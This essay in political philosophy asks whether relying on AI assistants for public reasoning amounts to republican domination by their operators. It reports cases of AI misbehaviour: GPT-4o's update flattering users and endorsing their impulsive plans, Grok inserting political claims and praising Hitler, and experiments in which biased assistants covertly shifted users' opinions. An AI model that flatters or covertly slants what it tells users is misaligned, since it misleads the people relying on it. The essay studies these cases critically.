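# Whether dependence on AI intermediaries in public reasoning amounts to domination

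## What the question is and which ideas it needs

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between a person and the information, arguments or people they reason with. The most familiar kind is the assistant, a chatbot that selects, summarises, explains and advises on request. Every assistant has an operator, the company or public body that trains, configures and can change it. People sometimes use assistants for public reasoning, which means forming, exchanging and contesting views on matters that citizens decide together. For example, someone might ask an assistant what a ballot measure would do, or how to word an objection to a planning application.

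The term "domination" comes from republican political theory, a tradition with roots in ancient Rome and no tie to any modern party. A person is dominated when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. Republican theorists count this as a loss of freedom, even when whoever holds the power is kind. The question is whether people who reason about public matters through an AI assistant are dominated and, if so, by whom and how much.

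Political theorists have already asked this question about older technology. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argued that the algorithms behind online advertising and social media feeds dominate their users, who have almost no way to hold the algorithms or their developers to account. AI assistants raise the question in a different form because they write answers themselves, whereas a feed ranks what other people wrote. A user in a hurry may read nothing beyond the assistant's answer.

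### A voter and a water measure

Suppose a town is about to vote on leasing its waterworks to a private company. One resident wants to vote responsibly and has one evening to prepare. She asks the only AI assistant she uses for a summary of the measure, the best arguments on each side, and then advice. The summary is accurate, and informed supporters and opponents would recognise the arguments as their own. The advice follows from the priorities she typed in and comes with a note on what nobody yet knows about future water bills. She votes the next morning, better informed than she would have been without the assistant.

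By any ordinary standard of good advice, nothing is wrong here. The case is deliberately favourable to the assistant, because if the answers were false or slanted, everyone would object without needing a theory of freedom to explain why. But even though the answers are good, the operator could have set the assistant to answer differently, she would probably not have noticed, and she had no say in how it was set. Whether this reduces her freedom depends on what freedom is.

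### Freedom as non-interference

Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford, gave the account of freedom that republicans argue against. He called it negative liberty: a person is free to the degree that no human being interferes with their activity, so that political liberty is the area within which they can act unobstructed by others. (His other concept, positive liberty, is the wish to be one's own master, with one's reason in charge of one's impulses.)

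For Berlin, coercion is deliberate interference by other people. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air or understand the darker pages of Hegel is merely unable to do so, and is not to that degree unfree. Berlin allowed an exception where a person can trace the inability to arrangements that other people have made, as some do with poverty. By this standard, a voter who cannot follow a long lease contract has lost no liberty, and an assistant that explains it adds to what she can do without taking any liberty away.

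Berlin was just as clear that negative liberty concerns the area of control and not its source. A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a great deal of personal freedom, perhaps more than some democracies would. For Berlin, the question "Who governs me?" is logically distinct from "How far does government interfere with me?", and only the second bears on negative liberty. In the voter's case, nobody interfered at all.

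### Freedom as non-domination

The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit thought that this answer left something out. Skinner took Berlin's lecture as his starting point in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, in the London Review of Books. He and Pettit rely on the case of a slave whose kindly master never gives a harsh order and lets him come and go as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, so on a plain reading of negative liberty he is free. Yet he needs his master's permission for everything he does, and the master can withdraw it at any time. Pettit, in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, traced the image to the Romans, who thought that having a master, a *dominus*, was itself what made a person unfree. As Dahl and Nexø summarise the argument, it extends to a wife whose husband has legal power over her and to the subject of an all-powerful king, even where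 husband and king leave them alone.

In the seminar draft *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives an example closer to public reasoning. An employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but at election time lets the worker say anything. On Pettit's view, the worker then has latitude of speech but not liberty of speech, because what the worker may say still depends on the employer's will.

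Pettit's best-known definition dates from 1997. Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes it as the seminal one. On this definition one person has dominating power over another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. The first person is able to interfere with the second.
2. That ability is arbitrary, in a sense explained below.
3. It reaches at least some of the choices open to the second person.

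Each condition needs some unpacking before it can bear on an assistant.

Pettit's notion of interference is broader than force. Someone interferes in a choice when they remove an option, replace it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it to the chooser, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Misrepresentation includes deceiving people and manipulating how they understand their options. This matters here because an operator has no police and cannot fine anyone, but it may well be able to affect how a voter understands a lease. Interference must also be more or less intentional, and it must make the person's choice worse. Hamilton illustrates the first requirement with someone who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat on the Metro. The other passenger loses the seat but suffers no injustice. Hamilton also quotes Pettit's 2011 remark that freedom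 requires open doors as well as "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it".

Pettit calls a power of interference arbitrary when nothing checks it, whether or not its use is capricious or unjustified. He distinguishes this arbitrary *power* of interference from a power of arbitrary *interference*, which would be a power to do unreasonable things. An operator might have an excellent reason for every line in its assistant's instructions and still hold arbitrary power in Pettit's sense. He put the idea more plainly in 1996, in wording that Hamilton quotes, when he said that the powerful party can interfere "with impunity and at will". Pettit now prefers to speak of uncontrolled power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018, revised 2025) calls this change wise, because people naturally contrast arbitrary power with power that has good reasons behind it.

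Pettit holds that power over any choice may be somewhat bad, but he reserves the serious complaint, that someone dominates a *person*, for power over the basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as communicating and associating with others. He says the list changes with technology and culture. Making up one's mind about a public vote seems a strong candidate for the list, though Pettit does not mention it.

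All three conditions rest on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the robustness requirement. To be free, a person must not only be left alone now but also be protected if others come to want to interfere. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because he lacks that protection.

The voter's situation differs from the slave's in a way that affects our intuitions. Hamilton points out that a slave will tailor his actions to the master's interests, so the master controls him without having to act. Much of what repels people about the kindly master is that the slave has to watch and flatter him. The voter does neither. She isn't afraid of the operator and may not know its name. Pettit's account allows for such a case, because he holds that people can be dominated without knowing it until later, although the powerful party must know that it has the power. So the voter's contentment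 doesn't refute the charge of domination, but a defender of the charge can't expect her case to arouse as much sympathy as the slave's.

### The argument in five premises

The case for calling the voter's situation domination runs as follows.

1. Someone other than the user decides what the assistant says.
2. The holder of that power can use it to interfere in the user's choices.
3. The user depends on the assistant and cannot check it.
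4. The people subject to the power do not control it.
5. Such power is domination even if its holder never misuses it.

Most of this argument applies Pettit's definition of domination to AI intermediaries. Premises 1 and 2 together give the capacity to interfere in certain choices, premise 4 gives the arbitrary basis, and premise 5 is the republican account of freedom.

Dependence is an addition to the 1997 wording. It comes from Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, who argued in 2010 that power over someone plausibly requires that they cannot easily leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point through exit costs, meaning what a person loses by ending a relationship. In its example, a worker who can readily find an equally good job depends too little on the present boss to be dominated. The condition is worth including because without it, nearly everyone might count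 as dominating someone. The voter's eloquent neighbour could also mislead her about the lease, but few people would say that he dominates her, since he is one voice among several and she can stop listening.

Premise 3 combines dependence with an inability to check, but a person can have one without the other. The voter might be able to switch easily to a rival assistant and still have no way to tell whether either is fair.

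Each premise can fail while the others hold, and small changes to the story bring this out.

- Suppose the answers came out of a training process that nobody could aim at any topic, and nobody could adjust them afterwards. Then premise 1 fails. There may be faults in the answers, but there is no doorkeeper. Hamilton reports a related argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no wills of their own and so cannot be dominating agents, though they grant that an algorithm might transmit the will of its creators.
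- Suppose the operator could alter the layout and tone of the answers but nothing that affected how the voter understood her options. Premise 2 fails.
- Suppose she had sat through the council hearings and used the assistant only to tidy her notes. She could spot a distortion and could do without the help, so premise 3 fails.
- Suppose the townspeople, through some body answerable to them, could inspect and reverse the operator's settings for local ballot questions. The operator's power would still exist, but it would no longer be uncontrolled, and premise 4 fails.

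Premise 5 is a different kind of claim, because no discovery about the voter or the operator could settle it. Critics of the republican account accept that such power exists but deny that its mere existence makes anyone unfree. At the other extreme, the philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that even a friendly superintelligent AI would be humanity's master.

Whether this dependence amounts to domination is also partly a question of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records wide agreement that domination comes in degrees and that someone can suffer it even though nobody has total power over them. Premises 2, 3 and 4 can each hold to a greater or lesser extent. An operator may be able to shift a voter's view of a measure slightly or a great deal, doing without the assistant may take her ten minutes or a week of reading, and the public may have some control over the operator without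 having much. Pettit's threshold is whether people can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. People can meet this threshold without being perfectly insulated from that power, since the power may be trivial, or social norms may restrain it where the law does not.

### Complaints that sound similar

The charge of domination is easy to confuse with other objections to assistants that have different remedies. Pettit distinguishes two causes for concern when another agent can interfere with you. The first is that the agent might actually do it, and this concern should rise and fall with the probability. The second is that you are under the agent's power at all, and this concern remains however low the probability falls. He contrasts this situation with one in which some agent might *come to have* such power. If the premises hold,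 the operator gives the voter both causes for concern, whereas a thief who may one day steal the operator's passwords gives her only the first.

Error belongs with the worries about probability. If the assistant tells the voter that the lease runs for fifteen years when it runs for thirty, the mistake could swing her vote, and she has good reason to be angry. But nobody intended the mistake, so it isn't interference. A more accurate assistant would fix it but leave the operator's power unchanged. Similarly, an old reference book full of mistakes misleads its readers but doesn't dominate them, because nobody can now alter it.

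Bias is a systematic lean in the answers, say towards privatisation. It resembles error if it came unnoticed from the training text, and it is interference if the operator introduced it to win the vote. A researcher can look for either kind by comparing answers across many questions. The voter's assistant would pass this test, which would show that its answers are even-handed under the present settings, but not who can change those settings.

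Manipulation is the concept closest to domination, because Pettit counts it as a form of interference. Manipulating a voter is a use of power, whereas the charge of domination is about having that power. Proof that an operator had never manipulated anyone would therefore answer the charge of manipulation but not the charge of domination, just as a slave is still unfree under a master who has never interfered.

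*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes a demand that falls between these positions. It holds that a framework which unilaterally constrains, at scale, the cognitive environments users have come to rely on needs a justification, including an explanation of how those users could consent to it or contest it. The paper bases this demand on cognitive liberty, a right to control one's own thinking. Republicans also demand contestability, but the paper's demand applies once someone has actually intervened, while republicans would make theirs before any intervention.

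Loss of skill is the complaint furthest from domination. If the voter hands every ballot question to an assistant, she may lose the ability to interpret a measure herself. That could happen just as easily with an assistant she owned and controlled, so it doesn't require a powerful party, and Berlin would class it with the inabilities that are not in themselves unfreedom. But it is relevant to premise 3, because the less she can do unaided, the harder it is for her to leave, and an operator she first relied on for convenience can end up with power over her that neither of them planned.

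## Who holds the power over what an assistant says

Premise 1 is that someone other than the user decides what the assistant says. For Pettit and Lovett, only an agent can dominate, so bad weather can ruin a person's plans but can't dominate her. Lovett, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that "to be dominated is to have a master". The master must be able to choose whether to interfere and, on Pettit's account, must know that it can.

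Pettit defines agency broadly. A system is an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Groups can be agents too. His examples are a local council that works out how to deal with whatever dangers arise on the roads or the beach, and a team of lifesavers who follow ready-made plans for a swimmer in trouble. The council would dominate residents if it had the power to discriminate against one part of town, and the lifesavers would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A company that makes and carries out plans clearly counts as an agent, and so does a government. It is less clear whether the model that writes the answers does. The laws and markets around the company are not agents, though some theorists think they can still dominate people.

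### The model itself

The trained model inside an assistant might meet Pettit's standard, since it carries out an open range of tasks and adjusts to what each user types. Lovett's standard is stricter. He thinks a dominator needs a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or desires.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues, without settling that question, that models can exercise power. His argument starts from how companies train them. One copy of a model writes two answers to each of many prompts. Another copy ranks the answers against a written list of principles, which Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, calls a constitution. The company uses these rankings to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjusts the original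 model until its answers score well.

Anthropic's first constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles overlapped, conflicted and had no order of priority. Lazar concludes that the model did most of the interpreting. By his definition, an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people and that its designers and deployers could not foresee and control. He adds that this doesn't make the system morally responsible.

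It doesn't make the system a master in Pettit's sense either, though a comparison with managers gives some reason to hesitate. *Up Close and Personal*, a paper on domination at work, points out that managers have some discretion of their own, so a worker may be dominated by a manager as well as by the firm's owners. A model that decides how to apply vague principles has somewhat similar discretion. But a manager who dislikes a worker can choose whether to act on it, whereas a model whose answers are tilted against the water lease by a quirk of training hasn't thereby chosen to tilt them. If a model did choose, and its operator could not correct it, it might itself count as a master.

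So the charge of domination doesn't cover anything in an answer that nobody chose and nobody could have foreseen. This excludes less than it may seem to. *Up Close and Personal* notes that Pettit wants to count the distant owners of a large corporation as dominating its workers, even though the owners may know those workers only as numbers on a page. By the same reasoning, an operator dominates a voter if it can decide how the assistant treats a topic and knows that it can, even if it has never heard of her and didn't pick the words she reads.

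### What an operator can change

Operators can change an assistant's answers by retraining the model, editing its system prompt, or filtering what goes into the model or what comes out. Retraining is slow but can alter the model's behaviour on almost any subject. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Editing it is the quickest of these methods, and one edit can affect everyone who uses the assistant.

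On 14 May 2025, Grok, an assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to people who had asked about unrelated things, such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

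In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, including some that praised Hitler. xAI apologised and this time blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours, rather than a rogue employee. The update instructed Grok, among other things, to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

In a third episode that month, users found that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI said that the model had no opinions of its own and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. Sparks and Jayaram allowed that an algorithm might transmit its creators' will. Grok 4 seems to have done so without anyone telling it to, although xAI could then change the instructions to discourage it.

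In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and OpenAI released the update anyway.

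These cases are much better evidence that operators can manipulate public opinion than that they do. In each case, a few people inside a company changed what an assistant told a very large number of users, and the company then changed it back. But the cases are poor evidence of actual manipulation. OpenAI didn't set out to make its model flatter people, and an accident isn't interference. The May change to Grok was deliberate and political, but so clumsy that users noticed almost at once.

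They also bear on Pettit's requirement that dominators know their power. Since May 2025, it has been hard to believe an operator who claims not to know that its settings could push a political claim at millions of people.

Whoever rewrote Grok's prompt that night was also in a different position from xAI. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke argues that a mugger with a gun in a park doesn't dominate his victims if he is just an ordinary criminal who hasn't been caught yet. His capacity to interfere is opportunistic, because it depends on favourable circumstances. A husband under traditional marriage law has a robust capacity, because law and custom support him even when circumstances change. The unauthorised editor was more like the mugger, since xAI treated the edit as a violation and reversed it. If xAI's leadership had added the same instruction, it would have been using its authority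 as the assistant's owner. Pettit thinks muggers do dominate while they have the chance, but on either view the company is the more serious candidate for a dominating power.

### Intermediary power

Lazar's theory helps explain why an operator's power differs from older kinds. He distinguishes extrinsic power, which sets the conditions in which people deal with each other, from intermediary power, which operates through whatever connects them. A law against groping is an example of extrinsic power, and people can still break it if they risk a penalty. Meta used intermediary power in its virtual world Horizons when it removed the option of moving one user's avatar into another's personal space. Lazar sees a similar removal of options when an AI company trains a model not to help with certain requests.

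People relied on intermediaries long before AI. Lazar's examples include brokers, matchmakers and Iago in *Othello*, who learns what each person believes and uses that to influence them. They have what Lazar calls *agential* intermediary power, which adapts to the individual, but which one person can exercise over only a few others. Languages and legal systems also come between people. Lazar calls their power *structural*. It affects whole populations, but no single speaker can decide to change a language.

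Algorithmic intermediaries can affect as many people as a language does while adjusting to each person as Iago did, and their owners can redirect them. Lazar gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that politically polarising material would spread less. The change reached billions of people without anyone else having to agree to it. An assistant fits this description even better than a feed does, because it writes a new answer for each question.

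The theory also covers the power that people on the same system have over each other, not just the company's power over them. Lazar stresses that intermediaries shape this power between people, and he thinks that other people cause many, perhaps most, of the harms of digital life. In the July episode, xAI reported that the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in posts by X users. Outsiders can therefore influence an assistant through the material it draws on, but the operator can end that influence by no longer using the material.

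Lazar is not a republican. He thinks nobody can eliminate the possibility of interference, and that trying to would be undesirable. But his account of who has the power doesn't depend on that view, so republicans can use it.

### A government behind the operator

Roman republicans had separate words for domination by private parties (*dominium*) and domination by the state (*imperium*). An assistant can expose its users to both if a government can tell the operator what the answers should be.

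China's government can do so openly. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power. Services capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should test their models on a bank of questions that the models ought to refuse, and the models should refuse at least 95% of them. The models should also refuse no more than 5% of a bank of questions that they ought to answer, so a company can't comply by having its assistant avoid politics altogether.

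In an example from *Up Close and Personal*, a kidnapper forces someone at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The guard doesn't dominate the prisoner, because the guard has no real choice and both are subject to the kidnapper's will. A Chinese company whose assistant must refuse a question is in something like the guard's position, and the state holds the power on that question. On the many subjects where the rules leave the company free to choose, its users are subject to the company's power as well.

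The American case is weaker. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out. The order covers only what agencies buy, so a company could lose federal sales over certain design choices but would still be free to offer the public a model that includes them. If a company decided that maintaining two versions was too expensive, the government's conditions might shape the answers that ordinary users get, but the company would still have made that decision.

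A government that would have to pass a new law to gain power over what an assistant says doesn't yet dominate anyone through it. The government with that power may also be foreign. Hamilton argues that algorithms give company executives and foreign parties power over domestic politics, and that states struggle to hold multinational firms to account. Someone who uses an assistant from another country may be exposed to the power of both its operator and that country's government, and she can't vote for either.

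### Can laws and markets dominate?

An operator might reply that it has no real choice either. If users prefer a flattering assistant, a company that won't provide one will lose them to a competitor that will. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as making a similar argument, that market forces dominate people because producers must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business, regardless of what they think is worth making. Offering a better or cheaper product doesn't challenge this arrangement, because such competition is how the market already works.

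Rafeeq Hasan makes a more general argument in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021). He thinks that institutions themselves dominate, so that slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. He calls Pettit and Lovett's view "dyadic" because it always treats domination as a relation between two agents. Structural theorists point to people who have no master yet, such as a person without property who works for no one today but can't earn a living unless she finds a boss. She already seems unfree, and this can't be because of any particular boss.

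Gädeke takes a position between the two. In her example, a woman in a sexist society avoids every relationship that would give a man power over her. She is still subject to norms that determine how everyone interprets a woman's refusal, and she has no say in those norms. Gädeke calls this *systemic* domination. It comes from the daily behaviour of many "peripheral agents", who sustain the norms without being anyone's master. She accepts that individuals dominate too, as long as the norms support them, whereas Hasan denies that individuals as such ever do. Gädeke also denies that a system has any power beyond that of the people acting within it.

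Pettit and Lovett accept most of these facts but describe them differently. They hold that social structures give some people the means to dominate others, so we should often change them, but that the structures don't themselves dominate anyone. On Pettit's view, the woman who avoids men is at risk of domination but isn't yet dominated. Hasan calls this "the facilitation view" and objects that it makes a slaveholder essentially the same as a bandit in an alley, since each has uncontrolled power over a victim and they differ only in where they got it.

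*Up Close and Personal* defends the facilitation view against the political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who argues that workers have many masters because every capitalist helps to uphold the system that forces them to find a boss. The paper replies that a think-tank employee who writes in favour of free markets also helps to uphold it, as does a worker who respects property law. It seems odd to call all of these people masters. It is simpler to say that they help to *cause* domination by employers. Anyone who objects to this domination then has a reason to change its causes, and can call for radical reform without a second concept of domination.

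Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, considers AI systems in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration, where a decision can determine whether someone gets treatment or benefits. She argues that these systems have arbitrary power over people's basic liberties, and that the root cause lies in the structure of society, particularly gaps in the law. She thinks transparency wouldn't be enough, and gives the example of a dictator who explains exactly when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They would understand him better, but nothing would force him to serve their interests. Inviting citizens to help design a system also achieves little, she argues, if developers can ignore them. Citizens need legal backing for their part in the decisions, which she calls "participation teeth".

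In her thesis, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas says that developers dominate the users of such systems in at least three ways: through the distribution of decision-making power, the technical limitations of AI systems, and social structures that empower developers and disempower users. Pettit could accept nearly all of this, since developers are the ones who dominate and the surrounding structures help explain how they can. Her argument needs some adjustment before it applies to assistants, because an assistant that explains a ballot measure doesn't decide whether anyone gets medical care. But her point about the law still applies. An operator can rewrite its system prompt on its own authority because the law treats the assistant as the company's product and, with some exceptions, leaves its settings to the company.

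The purely structural view fits assistants less well than it fits wage labour. Most people without property must find an employer, but nothing comparable forces the voter to consult an assistant about the lease. Gädeke's view fits better in one respect. She thinks a language doesn't normally disempower its speakers, because each of them takes part in making and changing its rules, and users of an assistant have no such role. But unequal standing is central to what she means by domination, and users aren't a group that society marks as inferior, as women are in her example.

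Structural theories are most persuasive when nobody can direct the power they describe. Lazar's account helps here because an algorithmic intermediary's power is structural in its effects, yet someone can redirect it. Competition also did not dictate what the operators did in 2025. No commercial pressure obviously required xAI to tell Grok not to worry about offending people, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering model that many users had rated highly. Markets narrow an operator's choices but leave it enough freedom for premise 1 to hold.

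### Who decides what the voter reads

In the voter's case, the operator holds the power. The people in charge of the system prompt could add a sentence tonight about how to present the privatisation of public services, and everyone who asked about the water lease tomorrow would get answers written under that instruction. The company knows this, and neither the voter nor the town council can add or remove such a sentence. The operator has this power even though the model produced the summary of the lease and probably nobody at the company has heard of her town or thought about how the assistant should describe its waterworks. No government has told the company how to handle local ballot measures, so the state does not share the power here, though it would if she lived somewhere with rules like China's.

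Premise 1 is therefore true of the assistant's settings but not of every sentence it produces. The same slanted sentence about water bills could come from an accident of training or from an instruction, and the voter couldn't tell which by reading it.

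## Whether an assistant's answers can interfere with a person's choices

The operator can change what its assistant writes about the water lease. According to Premise 2, the operator can use this power to interfere in people's choices. This claim needs its own argument, because people affect each other's choices all the time without interfering in them. For example, a friend who talks the voter out of her opinion changes how she will vote but leaves her as free as before.

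### Removing, replacing and misrepresenting options

Pettit's three forms of interference are removing an option, replacing it and misrepresenting it. They correspond roughly to his doorkeeper's powers to close a door, jam it or conceal it. Whether an assistant's answer does any of these depends on which choice is at issue. The voter's main choice is whether to vote for the lease, vote against it or stay at home. Before that, she makes smaller choices, such as which arguments to look into and whether to write to the council.

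An assistant's answers can't remove the option of voting against the lease, since both boxes will be on the ballot paper whatever it writes. Its operator can remove smaller options, though, for example by making it refuse to draft a letter opposing the lease. The voter would then lose a convenient way of objecting, but she could still write the letter herself.

An operator could replace an option by penalising it. If it suspended the accounts of people who asked for leaflets against the lease, the option of asking for a leaflet would become the option of asking for one and losing the account. One-sided refusals work in a similar way on a smaller scale. If the assistant drafts letters supporting the lease in seconds but won't draft letters opposing it, a voter who opposes the lease has to spend an evening writing her own. An assistant that refuses to help with ballot questions at all burdens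 both sides equally, and the voter can see that she has to look elsewhere.

Misrepresentation is the form of interference that an assistant is best placed to commit. The plainest case is a deliberate false claim. If the operator had the assistant tell people that the thirty-year lease runs for fifteen years, the voter would be deciding about a lease that nobody has offered.

A slanted summary can have the same result even if it contains no false sentences. It might open with the money the town saves in the first year and mention the company's right to raise prices in half a line near the end. Whether leaving out an argument misleads the voter depends on what she asked for. She asked for the best arguments on each side, so if the operator has set the assistant to leave out the strongest argument against the lease, the list misrepresents the case against it. If she had asked for three reasons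 to vote yes, the same omission would not have misled her.

### Persuasion that leaves the choice intact

An assistant can change the voter's mind without interfering with her choice, because interference has to make the choice worse. Suppose it correctly points out that the contract lets the company raise prices every year, and she decides to vote no. Both options are still open to her on the same terms as before, and she understands them better.

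How much an answer changes people's opinions makes no difference to whether it interferes with their choices. An argument that converts everyone who reads it may simply be a good argument. Most of the experiments described below measured how far people's opinions moved, which doesn't by itself show that anyone interfered with them.

A useful test is whether the voter would still give the answer the same weight if she learned how and why the operator had chosen its content. A sound argument about prices would clearly pass this test and the false fifteen-year figure would fail it, but some cases are harder to classify.

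*Selective truth.* True but selective information misrepresents a person's options when it comes from a source that she has been led to treat as impartial. A leaflet from the campaign for the lease lists only benefits, but nobody thinks it makes voters less free, because they expect a campaign leaflet to be one-sided. The same list from an assistant misleads someone who asked for a balanced summary, because she assumes the selection is fair. Oddly, this means that an operator could escape part of the charge by openly taking a side.

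Any summary has to choose a framing, and the same lease can be described as "bringing in private investment" or "handing over the waterworks." *Playing with the dials of belief* discusses a hypothetical operator that makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. Although this change sounds neutral, it could mute complaints about policing but not complaints about taxation, without showing users any false statements, if the model's training had more often flagged anger about policing as abusive.

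A framing plausibly misrepresents when the operator chose it to steer the reader *and* it works only while the reader doesn't know about it. Treating every framing the user would reject on learning of it as interference would be too broad, since a fierce partisan may reject even a fair summary because it gives the other side a hearing. An operator that adopted the soothing tone out of concern for its users, and didn't foresee the lopsided effect, would not have interfered with them, though it would still be able to do the same thing on purpose.

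*Withdrawal of help.* OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a public backlash, according to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. On some accounts of freedom, it also made those users less free. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that a person's freedom consists of everything they could do or be, given the resources within their reach and the ways they could use them. They count information and AI systems as resources, so taking an assistant away shrinks the set of things its users can do, just as gaining access expanded it.

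A person can lose freedom in Sen's sense without suffering interference in Pettit's. A neighbour who stops giving someone lifts to work hasn't confined them to their house. Withdrawing an assistant comes closer to interference when the operator does it to affect a particular choice, for instance by switching off help with the lease a week before the vote because the polls look bad. Threatening to switch it off unless people act a certain way would be replacement, since it attaches a penalty to acting otherwise. The choice of baseline is also a problem, since someone who cancelled the local paper because the assistant was so good may be worse off after losing the assistant than if she had never had it.

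### How far assistants can move opinions

These concerns matter only if assistants can affect what people think, and there is evidence that they can. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 responses from UK adults who discussed political issues with language models. The study covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the researchers instructed each model to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. On average across conditions, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect.

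The models' persuasiveness depended partly on their instructions and on the training a company gives a model after the initial phase. Operators control both, which is particularly relevant to premise 2. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from building a model with a hundred times the computing power. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

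*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose their issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted participants' views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

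The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a human. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

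These experiments measured persuasion, much of which may have been honest. Fact-checking in the 2025 experiments rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. In the earlier experiments, telling a model to use fabricated information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Lying seems neither to help nor to hurt a persuader much, so an operator that wanted to misrepresent the lease could expect most users not to notice.

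In a December 2025 Nature paper, Hause Lin and colleagues tested something closer to the voter's situation. Their chatbots argued for candidates in national elections and for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Scientific American reported that in the American presidential race, the chatbots moved people by a couple of points, more than one would expect from a campaign advertisement. Roughly a third of the effect persisted after a month, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

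The ballot measure on psychedelics produced the largest shifts, though only 500 people took part. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued in favour, and suggests that people's loyalties are less entrenched on single issues. A water lease is probably more like that measure than like a presidential race, because most residents won't have thought about it before and their party may not have told them what to think.

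### Slants that users did not notice

When a chatbot argues with someone, that person can see it is arguing. The voter asked for a summary, so experiments in which the assistant was only supposed to help are a better guide to her case.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

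*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing, some with an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured it. Afterwards, the opinions of those with the assistant were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote unaided. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less. About 30% of those with the biased assistant accepted none of its suggested words, but their opinions still shifted.

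The second experiment measured opinions weeks beforehand and used four other topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Again, opinions moved towards the assistant's side. Most people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. This is much closer to what premise 2 requires than the open arguments are, because most people didn't recognise the influence.

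*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how a biased AI assistant could influence writers without winning any argument. Its researchers interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their own AI-assisted writing sessions. The writers had shifted from drawing ideas out of memory to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's suggestions. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, but if the pattern is general, an assistant can determine which ideas a writer considers.

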